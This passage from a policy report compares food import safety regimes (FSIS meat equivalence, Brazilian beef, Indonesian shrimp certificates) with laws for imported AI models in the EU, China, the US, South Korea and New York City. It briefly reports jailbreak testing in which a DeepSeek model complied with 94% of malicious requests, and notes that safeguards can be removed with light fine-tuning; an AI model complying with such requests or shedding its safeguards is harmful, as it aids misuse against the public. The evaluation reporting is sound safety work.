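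*Guideline for Countries on the Food Safety and Inspection Service's Equivalence Process* (2016), from the US Department of Agriculture agency that oversees meat, gives an example from raw beef. American slaughterhouses control dangerous E. coli partly with antimicrobial treatments, which some countries forbid. Those countries can still qualify as equivalent if they keep carcasses cleaner during slaughter and their governments test enough meat to show that the bacteria are absent at the end.

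### How the United States approves a country's meat

A foreign plant can sell meat to the United States only if FSIS has approved its country. The foreign government applies in writing and fills in a questionnaire, attaching its food safety laws and policies. The questions cover who runs the inspection service, its legal powers, plant hygiene, hazard control plans, and testing for chemical residues and microbes. If the system looks equivalent to the American one on paper, FSIS auditors visit the country's government offices, laboratories and plants to see whether the inspectors do what the documents describe. FSIS then publishes a proposal to admit the country, takes public comments and issues a final rule.

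After that, the foreign government decides which of its plants may export and sends FSIS the list. FSIS does not have to approve the plants one by one. *U.S. Food and Agricultural Imports* (Johnson 2020), a Congressional Research Service report, lists about 1,300 eligible plants in nearly 40 countries.

Approval depends on continuing checks. FSIS's *Verifying the Ongoing Equivalence of Foreign Food Safety Inspection Systems* requires each government to update its documents every year, including the previous year's test results and what it did about any violations. FSIS auditors must return at least once every three years. At the US port, inspectors check the certificate, label and general condition of every shipment, and a computer system picks some shipments for closer examination, such as laboratory tests. According to Johnson, if a shipment fails, later shipments of the same product from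 the same plant automatically get closer inspection.

A meat importer therefore has much less to find out than WanaBana did. It has to buy from a listed plant and present the meat at the port.

For the foods it oversees, the FDA has a looser arrangement called systems recognition. It signed agreements with New Zealand in 2012, Canada in 2016 and Australia in 2017 after comparing their food safety systems with its own. Recognition helps the FDA decide where to send its few inspectors and reduces importers' verification duties for some finished food. But countries can export without it, as Ecuador could with fruit purée, and recognised countries do not have to send the FDA a list of approved plants. Losing recognition would mostly mean more paperwork and inspections, whereas a country that lost FSIS approval could no longer export meat.

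The FDA could not easily copy the meat system. Johnson counts more than 210,000 foreign food facilities registered with the agency, about 160 times the number of eligible meat plants. If the FDA required equivalence for all food, it would have to assess every country that sells Americans spices, fruit or fish, and block imports from those it had not yet assessed.

### How well the meat system has worked

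In September 2017, the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Food Safety and Inspection Service's Equivalency Assessments of Exporting Countries* found FSIS's initial approvals robust but its later checks weak. FSIS policy was to audit countries every one, two or three years, depending on their record, with annual audits for those given the lowest rating, "adequate". Of the 31 approved countries, 24 had that rating, and FSIS audited none of them annually between fiscal 2012 and 2015. It kept to the two-year schedule for only three of the seven countries rated "average". Auditors also skipped steps in their audit plans. The inspector general found no resulting danger to public health, but warned that the gaps made one more likely.

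FSIS is now doing better at auditing each country at least once every three years. USDA reports audits in 16 countries in 2025, when 37 were eligible to export. At that rate, FSIS would reach each country about every 28 months. Individual audits are still hard to predict, according to Food Safety News' *Imported food requires country audits and individual inspections of foreign food facilities*. The report on a visit to Chile in early 2025 went to the Chilean government that July and identified no immediate threat to public health.

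Very little meat fails inspection at the port. In 2025 importers presented 6.48 billion pounds of meat and poultry, and FSIS closely examined 7.7% of it. FSIS refused 49.2 million pounds, or 0.76% of the total, but later admitted 82% of that after importers corrected problems such as wrong labels. The remaining refusals were 0.14% of the total. Johnson's figures for fiscal 2010 to 2019, calculated the same way, range from 0.11% to 0.30%. These low rates could mean that the system works or that inspectors examine too little. But even if all the final refusals in 2025 came from the closely examined meat, only about 1.8% of that meat failed, which is fairly reassuring.

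The rate was highest that decade in 2017, the year of the Brazilian beef case. The United States had opened its market to Brazilian raw beef in August 2016. In March 2017, Brazilian police alleged that meat companies had bribed government inspectors. According to the German broadcaster DW, the scandal shut Brazilian meat out of major markets, and US inspectors began examining all fresh beef arriving from Brazil.

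By 22 June inspectors had refused 11% of Brazil's fresh beef, compared with 1% of shipments from the rest of the world. *Perdue* (2017), the USDA press release announcing the suspension of Brazilian fresh beef that day, reports 106 refused lots weighing about 1.9 million pounds. The Brazilian government had already stopped five plants from shipping. The percentages are not quite comparable, because inspectors examined all the Brazilian beef and only a sample from elsewhere. But if other countries' meat failed close examination at something like the 2025 rate of 1.8% or less, Brazil's rate was still at least six times as high.

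FSIS's *Final Report of an Audit Conducted in Brazil* (2019) describes what the inspectors found in 2017, mainly abscesses and banned tissue such as blood clots, bone and lymph nodes. When FSIS audited Brazil that May, it found that the Brazilian authority had no procedures for spotting conflicts of interest between inspectors and the plants where they worked, and did not verify that inspectors carried out their duties as instructed. One would expect this weakness after allegations of bribery. FSIS reported it less than a year after opening the market to raw beef, and only after the scandal broke.

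Equivalence depends on the honesty of foreign officials, which an auditor who visits every few years can't easily judge. In the Brazilian case, port checks provided the strongest evidence. They worked because anyone who opens a box of meat can see an abscess, whereas most defects in an AI model aren't so easy to see.

The suspension did put pressure on Brazil. The head of the country's beef exporters' association told DW that the American market was small but served as "a passport to other markets". When FSIS returned in June 2019, it visited 11 of the 31 plants certified to export. Carcass inspection was still inadequate at three of the seven beef slaughter plants, though Brazil corrected this before the audit ended. The United States readmitted the beef in February 2020, after 32 months. According to FSIS's *Final Report of an Audit Conducted of Brazil* (2024), the next audit was in September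 2022, more than three years after the last, and FSIS took another 18 months to issue the final report. The pandemic explains some of the delay between the visits, but that is a long time to go without auditing a country with that record.

### Certificates for Indonesian shrimp

The meat system covers a country's whole inspection service. A government can instead ask foreign officials to certify one product for one hazard, as the FDA did in 2025 after caesium-137 was found in Indonesian shrimp.

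US Customs scans nearly all sea containers for radiation, mainly to catch smuggled nuclear material. After these scans set off alarms, the FDA tested frozen shrimp from PT Bahari Makmur Sejati and found about 68 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) of caesium per kilogram. The FDA's intervention level is 1,200, so a single meal would have been very unlikely to hurt anyone. The FDA was concerned about people eating such food over a long period, and it took the contamination as a sign of insanitary conditions at the company. It put the company on an import alert and worked with shops to recall earlier shipments that had not set off an alarm.

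The FDA then found 732 becquerels per kilogram in cloves from another company, PT Natural Java Spice. The two firms were in different provinces of Java and sold different foods, so the problem evidently extended beyond one factory. The agency pointed to radioactive contamination discovered in 2020 at Serpong, near Jakarta, and to airborne debris from metal smelters.

On 3 October 2025 the FDA announced the certificate requirement, its first under the 2011 Act (FDA 2025). From 31 October, shrimp and spices from Java and from Lampung, a province on Sumatra, needed proof that they were free of caesium-137. The agency exempted containers already at sea by 13 October and screened them in other ways.

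FDA's *Import Alert 99-52* (2026) sets out two levels of proof. Most exporters need a government certificate for each shipment, issued by Indonesia's fisheries ministry for shrimp and by BPOM, the country's food and drug authority, for spices. The two companies with contaminated products must first convince the FDA that they have found and fixed the cause. They must then get a certificate, valid for at most a year, from a private auditor accredited under the FDA's programme. After getting it, they also need the same government certificate for each shipment. The FDA can reject any certificate it considers unreliable.

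Trade resumed quickly. Nugraha (2025) reported in *Indonesia’s Shrimp Shipments Pass U.S. Cesium-137 Inspection* that, by the fisheries ministry's count, 640 certified containers were shipped between 31 October and 10 December, in addition to two that had already passed inspection in the United States. Ishartini, the head of the ministry's quality agency, hoped the rest would go through without further checks because the United States now trusted Indonesia's certification.

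Two clean containers are weak evidence for that trust. If a third of all certified containers were contaminated, two chosen at random would both be clean 44% of the time. Inspectors would need to check 59 at random to have a 95% chance of finding a problem that affected one container in twenty. The radiation scanners at US ports are a better safeguard because they do not depend on Indonesia's certificates, though they may miss low levels of contamination.

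In March 2026, the requirement was still in force and both companies were on the list of firms with contaminated products. In June, Indonesia opened its first laboratory for testing fish products for radioactivity. Xinhua reported that the FDA and Indonesia's nuclear regulator had approved the laboratory. In October, the Indonesian government again vouched for the safety of its exports, citing rigorous testing, according to Antara News' *Indonesia guarantees safety of US-bound shrimp, spices* (2026). That assurance came from the exporting country, and the official reason for the new laboratory was to make Indonesian seafood more competitive.

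The fisheries ministry wants Indonesian shrimp to sell, so it has the same conflict of interest as a private auditor who wants to keep a client. The conflict matters less here than it did with Brazil's meat inspectors because caesium is easy to measure and the buyer's government can repeat the measurement. But the certificate covers only caesium. A certified container could still carry salmonella, for which the ordinary rules apply.

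### What AI equivalence would need

An importing government could accept a foreign AI regulator's work in place of some of its importers' checks if that regulator met three conditions. It would have to enforce binding safety rules, because a developer can drop a voluntary commitment at any time. To inspect a developer, it would need access to the model, the internal test results and the staff who ran the tests. It would also have to share its findings, as meat regulators do when they send FSIS their residue results each year. The Brazilian case suggests that the importing government should also check whether the regulator's staff are independent of the companies they inspect.

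The importing country would also need its own safety standard, as it would for a verification duty, or it would have nothing to compare the foreign system with.

The EU has the most complete system. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act identifies these models mainly by the amount of computing used in training. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't meet these requirements. It can also demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw the model.

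These powers apply mostly after release. A developer has to notify the Commission when its model is powerful enough for the stricter duties, but it doesn't need permission to sell it. The Commission therefore issues no approval that importers in another country could keep on file. It routinely checks that developers have assessed their models' risks, and it can run its own tests when the documents are insufficient or there are signs of a serious risk. The Act's powers over general-purpose models don't include entering a developer's offices, but the Act does allow the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement.

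China requires approval before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering the Chinese public generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion. By March 2025, the regulator had registered 346 services. Officials can inspect a service, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms.

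The 2024 technical standard for these assessments sets numerical pass marks. Reviewers check a sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The service answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also refuse at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a list of harmless ones. A foreign regulator could repeat tests like these, as it could repeat tests for caesium in shrimp.

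The Chinese standard behind the tests lists 31 risks, and the first group concerns political content such as undermining state power or national unity. Others are closer to what a Western regulator would care about, including discrimination, privacy and wrong answers in fields such as medicine. A high score could therefore reflect careful medical advice or avoidance of politics. An American importer would need the results broken down by risk, but the Chinese rules don't provide for sending them to foreign regulators.

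Registration also covers a different product from the one most American users get. It applies to a service offered to the public in China, including any filters the company has put around the model. An American host that downloads the weights gets the model without those filters. If a developer releases weights but offers no service to the Chinese public, the registration rules don't apply.

National AI safety institutes do the most relevant testing but have the least power. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. When their governments set them up, neither had legal power to demand access to a model or block its release, and both have relied on developers to grant access voluntarily, often before release. The two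 institutes share results, and in late 2024 they jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A wider network of institutes, which does not include China, has also run joint testing exercises.

| System | Binding safety rules? | Power to inspect? | Shares findings abroad? | What it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, strictest for the most capable models | Documents and model tests, but no entry to offices | Possible under a confidentiality agreement | Mainly whether developers assess and reduce their own risks |
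| China's registration | Yes, for public services in China | Yes | No provision for it | Training data, answers and refusals, with much weight on political content |
| UK and US institutes | No | Only by agreement with the developer | Yes, with partner institutes | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in selected models |

None of the three offers what FSIS requires of a meat exporter. They fall furthest short where importers most need help. The Chinese system is little use to American importers because it tests for largely different things and does not share its results abroad. For German importers of American models, the American institute's voluntary tests are a poor substitute for a regulator's approval.

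A country doesn't have to rely on the developer's home government, because the EU can test an American model on sale in Europe. New Zealand, for example, could use the Commission's findings about that model instead of waiting for the US government to regulate it. Medicines regulators already work this way. Since January 2024 the UK has had a faster route for medicines that regulators in the EU, the United States, Japan and several other places have approved. For AI, New Zealand would have to make sure its users get the same version as Europeans, since a developer can easily offer different filters in different markets.

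An importing country can also test open-weight models itself. In September 2025 CAISI published tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, while the American models tested complied with 8%. An American host would not have learned this from the Chinese government's approval of DeepSeek's own chatbot.

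Certificates for single hazards, like the Indonesian ones, look more achievable than full equivalence. Suppose a foreign institute certifies that a model recommends a dangerous dose of medicine in far fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. The importing country could check this by running 3,000 test conversations of the same kind. If the true rate were as high as one in 1,000, at least one dangerous answer would appear 95% of the time. The country could test every certified model this way, whereas FSIS can examine only a small share of the meat. It would still depend on the foreign regulator's honesty for anything such tests can't measure, such as how well the developer guards its files.

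A certificate can also identify a downloaded model more reliably than it can identify a container of shrimp. It can include a hash, a short code computed from the model file that changes if anyone alters the file. An importer could compute the hash of its own copy in minutes and, if the two match, know that it has the model the institute tested. But further training changes the hash, so a firm that adapts a certified model to its own business would need a new certificate or have to do the checks itself.

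## Which laws already make importers or deployers answer for foreign AI?

No country yet makes AI importers check foreign developers as thoroughly as American food importers are supposed to check foreign factories, but some laws contain parts of that duty. The European Union (EU) has written a duty for importers of AI systems but has postponed it. American carmakers already have to declare that certain software in their cars doesn't come from China or Russia. New York City has required employers since 2023 to get an independent audit of their hiring software, and two studies have examined the results.

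### Importers of high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act defines an importer as a person or company in the EU that places on the market an AI system carrying the name or trademark of a person or company outside the EU. Importers have duties only for high-risk systems. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm White & Case, these include systems for recruitment, education, policing, border control and access to essential services. High-risk systems also include AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a medical device.

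Suppose a Dutch distributor wants to sell an American program that ranks job applicants. Under the European Union's *Article 23*, it must first verify that:

- the American company has carried out a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements
- the company has drawn up the technical documentation
- the program has the CE mark, the label for products that meet EU rules, and comes with a declaration of conformity and instructions
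- the company has appointed an authorised representative, someone in the EU who deals with officials on its behalf

The distributor must also put its name and address on the product or its paperwork. It must keep the declaration, the instructions and any outside certificate for ten years, while a food importer generally keeps its records for two years.

The requirements behind this paperwork are fairly demanding, covering risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. But the American company usually decides for itself whether its program meets them. Among the stand-alone uses, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently involve an outside assessment body, as the European Union noted when it amended the Act in 2026. The distributor therefore checks that the company has assessed itself. Article 23 doesn't require the distributor to test the program,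 audit the company or repeat the check in later years. The food rule, by contrast, requires a yearly audit by default when a hazard could kill someone.

If an importer has "sufficient reason to consider" that an AI system breaks the rules or that somebody has falsified its documents, it must hold the system back until the company fixes the problem. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the importer must also warn the authorities. But an importer that checks only the documents will seldom have reason to suspect a problem. The penalties that Bamberger and Guzman proposed would apply even if the importer did not know about the problem.

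The European Union set the maximum fine for importers at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A distributor with a turnover of €5 million would risk at most €150,000. If it had a 3% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most €4,500, which would give it little financial reason to spend much on checking. The authorities can also order an unlawful system off the market, which would probably worry the distributor more.

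None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the amending law took effect six days earlier and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU delayed them because the technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the duties.

The amendments may also narrow the Act's duties, including those of importers. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law protects people well enough for these duties to be limited. The EU also clarified a grace period for systems already on sale. If the American company lawfully sells its program in Europe before December 2027, the distributor can keep selling it without the new checks until the company significantly changes its design. Software changes often, so this exemption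 may not last long.

The gap is larger when there is no importer. If a Dutch employer buys the program directly from the American company's website, the American company has placed it on the market and the employer is only a deployer. The deployer's duties, which start on the same dates, mostly concern its own use of the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, includes duties to keep the system's logs for at least six months and to tell workers about the system. Some deployers, including public bodies, must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, but they can rely on the maker's information for this.

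One of these duties does make the deployer check on its supplier. A public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU's database must not use it, and must tell the provider or distributor. The check takes a few minutes, has a clear answer and is difficult to fake, but a listing doesn't prove that the system is safe.

### Representatives of general-purpose models

The importer's duties cover finished systems, not the models inside them. Since 2 August 2025, the Act has instead required foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint an authorised representative before they place a model on the EU market. Friedl (2025), in an article for the law firm Taylor Wessing, notes that the EU already used such representatives in several other laws, including those on data protection and medical devices.

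The representative must verify that the developer has written the technical documentation and met its other obligations under the Act. It keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why.

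The representative must check whether the developer has complied with the law, which is closer to a real verification duty than anything importers have to do. But the developer chooses and pays the representative, as food suppliers do with their auditors, so a representative that reports its client loses the client. The Act sets fines for representatives for high-risk systems but not for those for general-purpose models, who therefore seem to risk little by keeping quiet. The Commission can fine the developer, but the developer may have no assets in Europe.

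Many open-weight models don't need a representative. The Act exempts a model if it has a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which licences qualify. A licence that allows only research use doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires large users to pay. A developer that gives the model away can sell optional support and still qualify.

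A Chinese laboratory can therefore release a medium-sized open model, and nobody in the EU has to answer for it even if Europeans use it widely. The laboratory must still publish a summary of its training data and follow EU copyright law, but if it doesn't, the AI Office has no local representative to contact.

### When the European firm becomes the provider

The guidelines sometimes put the developer's duties on a European firm. The Act calls the party responsible for a model its provider, normally the developer, even if a European company obtained the model outside the EU and built it into a product for Europeans. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, the European Commission (2025) treats the company that built the product as the provider.

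Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has released several of its Hunyuan models under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. A German company that used one in a product for German customers would become the model's provider. It would have to summarise the training data of a model it didn't train and, if the model had systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk. It could do very little of this without Tencent's help, so in practice the rule works as a ban.

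The Commission wanted every model in use in the EU to comply with the Act. But under its reading, a developer that ignores the Act and says nothing about Europe remains the provider, and a European company that uses the developer's model has no duties for the model itself. Oddly, European companies therefore take on more legal risk by using a model whose developer tries to stay out of Europe than one whose developer sells there unlawfully. A downstream company can still complain to the AI Office about the developer, and the complaint might be useful because the company knows the model from daily use.

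Under the Commission's test, a company also becomes a provider if it modifies a model using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's figure, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day at 40% of its top speed. At that rate, 100 chips would reach the lower limit in about ten days, and 1,000 chips would reach the higher one in just over three months.

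The Commission acknowledges that few companies currently cross these limits. Those that do must document only their own changes, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case they take on all the duties for such models. A firm that removes a model's safeguards with a day or two of training stays far below the limit, though the result may be much more dangerous than the original. The Commission calls its limit indicative, so it could still argue that such a firm had significantly changed the model's risk. The guidelines are also not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice may read the Act differently.

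### Paying for defective software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive contains a form of stand-in liability. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) applies the new rules to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, a day earlier than the original text provided. Each member state writes the rules into its own law. The directive's introductory text, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, counts AI systems and other software as products.

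If the Ohio patient whose program recommended twice the correct dose lived in Lyon, and a French company resold the program for its American maker, the French company would be the importer. She could claim from it as if it had made the program. She would have to prove that the program was defective and that the defect harmed her, but not that anyone was careless. She also wouldn't have to show that the American maker is out of reach, as she would under the American bill.

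The patient can also claim from the American maker's authorised representative. The directive defines a representative as anyone in the EU with a written mandate to carry out specified tasks for the manufacturer, which seems broad enough to include the representatives that the AI Act requires. If courts agree, a law office that took on a foreign developer for a modest annual fee could owe damages to everyone the model injures. Representatives would then charge much more or ask much harder questions. This liability would give them a stronger incentive to check the developer than anything in the AI Act does, but it would not cover the open models that need no representative.

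The French company cannot avoid liability by showing that it checked the American maker's product, and there is no cap on what it may owe. But careful checking could still help it in court. If the program is so complex that the patient would have great difficulty proving a defect, a judge can presume one once the patient shows that it is likely. The company could use good test results to rebut that presumption. Courts can also order defendants to disclose evidence, but only evidence they have, which gives careless importers a reason not to ask the maker for test reports.

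The directive compensates people, not companies, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program would have to sue under discrimination law instead.

The law is less clear about downloaded models. European Union product liability law excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a student who posts an altered model, but it may not protect Alibaba, which sells cloud services and benefits when its free models become popular. No court has decided the question. A company that builds a commercial product on a downloaded model is liable for the whole product, including the model's defects. A company that runs the model only for its own staff hasn't placed anything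 on the market, so it isn't an importer.

### The American bills

The AI LEAD Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would make a deployer liable as if it were the developer when courts can't reach the developer. Under section 101, a developer would be liable if it designed the system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express promise or sold a system in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. In the last case, it would be liable even if it "exercised all possible care".

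Deployers can't use their own care as a defence either. A clinic software firm that spent $200,000 testing a foreign model owes the same damages for a given injury as one that tested nothing. The bill therefore makes the domestic firm pay for the harm, but the firm benefits from testing only if it leads to fewer injuries, and that benefit matters little to a company with few assets. The bill would also apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before it became law, which deployers can no longer prevent.

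Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modifies a system takes on the developer's liability, but a change that only reduces risk doesn't count as a modification. A firm can therefore add a filter that blocks unusual doses without taking on that liability.

Section 401 would require foreign developers to name an agent who can receive legal papers and is a permanent resident of the United States. The Attorney General would publish a list of these agents and could ask a court to stop a developer that hasn't named one. This would help deployers as well as claimants, because a deployer can leave the case once a developer that can pay has joined it. Deployers would therefore have a reason to buy from registered developers with enough money to pay claims.

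But a rich Chinese developer could name an agent, appear in court, lose and still refuse to pay. The court would already have dismissed the deployer, so if the developer had no American assets, the patient would have to try to collect in China. Naming an agent doesn't guarantee payment, but a legislature could fix this by requiring foreign developers to keep a deposit or insurance in the United States.

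The liability rule covers downloaded weights better than European law does. A bank running a Chinese model on its own computers would count as a deployer and be liable to customers the model harms. The agent rule covers downloaded weights less well, because its ban on deploying without an agent applies to the foreign developer, not to the American companies that already have copies of its model.

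The bill is not law. Its sponsors introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee that day. In June 2026, BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking site, still listed the referral as the bill's last action. PolicyRisk, another tracker, shows that Senators Peter Welch and Angus King joined as cosponsors in March 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. They don't seem to have had foreign models in mind. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Durbin talks about protecting children online.

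Other bills in Congress differ on whether deployers should be responsible. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), drafted by Representative Jay Obernolte, puts its safety and reporting duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. An American cloud company that only hosts a Chinese model isn't a developer under its definitions. In October 2026, Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would hold both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Under that bill, an American company that ran a foreign agent could be prosecuted for the agent's hacking.

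### Where a car's software comes from

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, is the closest thing in American law to a customs declaration for AI. It covers the software that connects a passenger car to outside networks and the automated driving systems that can drive it without constant human supervision. From model year 2027, companies may not knowingly import or sell cars with either kind of software if a firm under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction supplied it. A ban on the connecting hardware follows in model year 2030.

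At least 60 days before the first import or sale of a model year, the carmaker or importer sends the department a declaration of conformity, certifying that its cars contain no banned software and that it has made enquiries to confirm this. The company can hire outside assessors and must keep its evidence for ten years in case the department asks for it. A violation can cost about $378,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and deliberate violations are crimes.

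The standard concerns only origin. A carmaker could truthfully declare a dangerous driving system from Germany, but it could not sell a car with an excellent one from Shenzhen. This makes the rule a poor model for safety regulation but much easier to enforce, because whether a Chinese company wrote a program has a definite answer. To find it, a carmaker may have to trace several layers of subcontractors.

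The rule's definition of "knowingly" also includes awareness of a high probability that the software is banned, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's wilful avoidance of the facts. The EU could have put a similar provision in Article 23, which requires an importer to act only if it has sufficient reason for doubt.

It is unclear whether the rule covers open-weight models. It exempts open-source software if all of its human-readable source code is available for anyone to use and change. A model's weights aren't readable code, so a Chinese open-weight driving model probably doesn't qualify. Even open-source software loses the exemption if a company modifies it for its own products and doesn't share the result. An importer rule for AI would have to specify whether weights count as open source.

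### South Korea's domestic representatives

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like EU law, it requires foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative, but only if they are large and have no address in the country. A company counts as large if it has worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million), AI sales in South Korea of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily Korean users.

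The representative reports to the science ministry on the developer's safety measures, which the Act requires for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also helps the developer meet its duties for "high-impact" uses such as health care and hiring. If the representative breaks the law while doing these jobs, the Act treats the foreign company as the offender. Korean representatives therefore have less reason than European ones to refuse to submit false reports for a client.

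A company that fails to appoint a representative can be fined up to 30 million won, about $20,000. For a company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won, that is 0.003% of revenue. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so in December 2026 companies have this duty but are not fined for ignoring it.

The Act covers some users of downloaded models, because it regulates companies that offer products or services using AI as well as those that develop it. A hospital software company in Seoul that builds on a Chinese open-weight model has to manage the risks of its own product, keep records and ensure human oversight if the use is high-impact. But these duties apply to the product, so the company doesn't have to find out how the developer trained or tested the model.

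### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the nearest tested case of a duty on deployers to have somebody else's AI checked, though it isn't about imports. Since July 2023, employers and employment agencies in the city have been allowed to use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The duty falls on the employer even if a foreign vendor made the tool.

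The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But Local Law 144 doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might well lose a discrimination case.

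When a vendor has its tool audited with data from many customers, an employer can use the result if it contributed its own data or hasn't used the tool before.

*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues, measured how many employers had followed the law. They asked 155 students to look up 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audits posted by 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants posted by 13 (3.3%).

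Those figures are low, but they aren't compliance rates, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does. A company that uses software to rank applicants but says its recruiters make up their own minds can conclude that it doesn't need an audit. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, complying with it or not using a tool at all. The compliance rate would be about 9% if half of the 391 employers used covered tools, and 46% if only a tenth did.

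Nearly all of the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Most hiring tools may be that even-handed, but an employer that gets a bad result can avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law doesn't cover it. Publishing a bad result would give rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit. The published audits therefore probably make the tools in use look better than they are.

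The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli's office published an audit covering roughly the first two years, in which the department had received two complaints. That low number doesn't show that employers were complying, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them. Complaining was also hard. When the auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, 75% never reached the department.

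The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Some of those might be lawful, since the auditors, like the students, had difficulty telling which tools the law covers. Even so, the gap suggests that the department was missing most of what it could have found.

A first violation carries a fine of up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day that an employer uses an unaudited tool is a separate violation. An employer that screened applicants on 260 working days could owe nearly $390,000. But the chance of being caught was so low that the fines can't have been much of a deterrent. The FDA has its shortcomings, but it does look for importers without a verification programme.

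The study and the audit point to different remedies. More inspectors would help with the violations the department missed, but less with employers that quietly decide they aren't covered, because an inspector would have to learn how each recruiter uses the software. A simpler remedy would be to make every employer that uses such software register it and, if the employer thinks the law doesn't apply, give its reasons. The EU will face a similar problem because the maker of an AI system can decide that the system isn't high-risk, although the authorities can review that decision. If a foreign maker decides this, its importer has nothing to verify.

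### How the laws compare

| Law | Who answers at home | What they must check or do | Penalty | In force in December 2026? | Does it reach downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, importers | The firm that first markets a foreign high-risk system | Confirm that the maker's assessment, documents, CE mark and representative exist | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No; starts December 2027 or August 2028 | Not directly, but a firm that builds its own high-risk system on them has the maker's duties |
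| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The developer's representative, or a firm that uses a model whose maker excluded the EU | Verify or meet the developer's duties under the Act | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, for the provider | Yes, with fines since August 2026 | Mainly if the model has systemic risk or its maker excluded the EU |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The importer and the maker's representative | No checks; pay for harm from defects | Damages without a cap | For products marketed from 9 December | Yes, in commercial products built on them |
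| AI LEAD Act | The deployer, if courts can't reach the developer | No checks; pay what the developer would have owed | Damages, and civil penalties in federal cases | No; a bill in committee | Yes, even for personal use |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Carmakers and importers | Declare that the software has no Chinese or Russian supplier | About $378,000 or twice the transaction's value; criminal penalties for deliberate violations | Yes, for software from model year 2027 | Probably, if they are in a car's driving or connection software |
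| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Representatives of large foreign companies, and firms that offer AI services | Report on the developer's safety measures; manage the risks of their own services | Up to 30 million won | Yes, but with fines on hold | Yes, for firms that offer services built on them |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers and employment agencies | Get a yearly bias audit, with no pass mark | Up to $1,500 per violation, counted daily | Yes, since July 2023 | Yes, if the employer screens applicants with them |

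## What can a deployer find out about a foreign model's safety?

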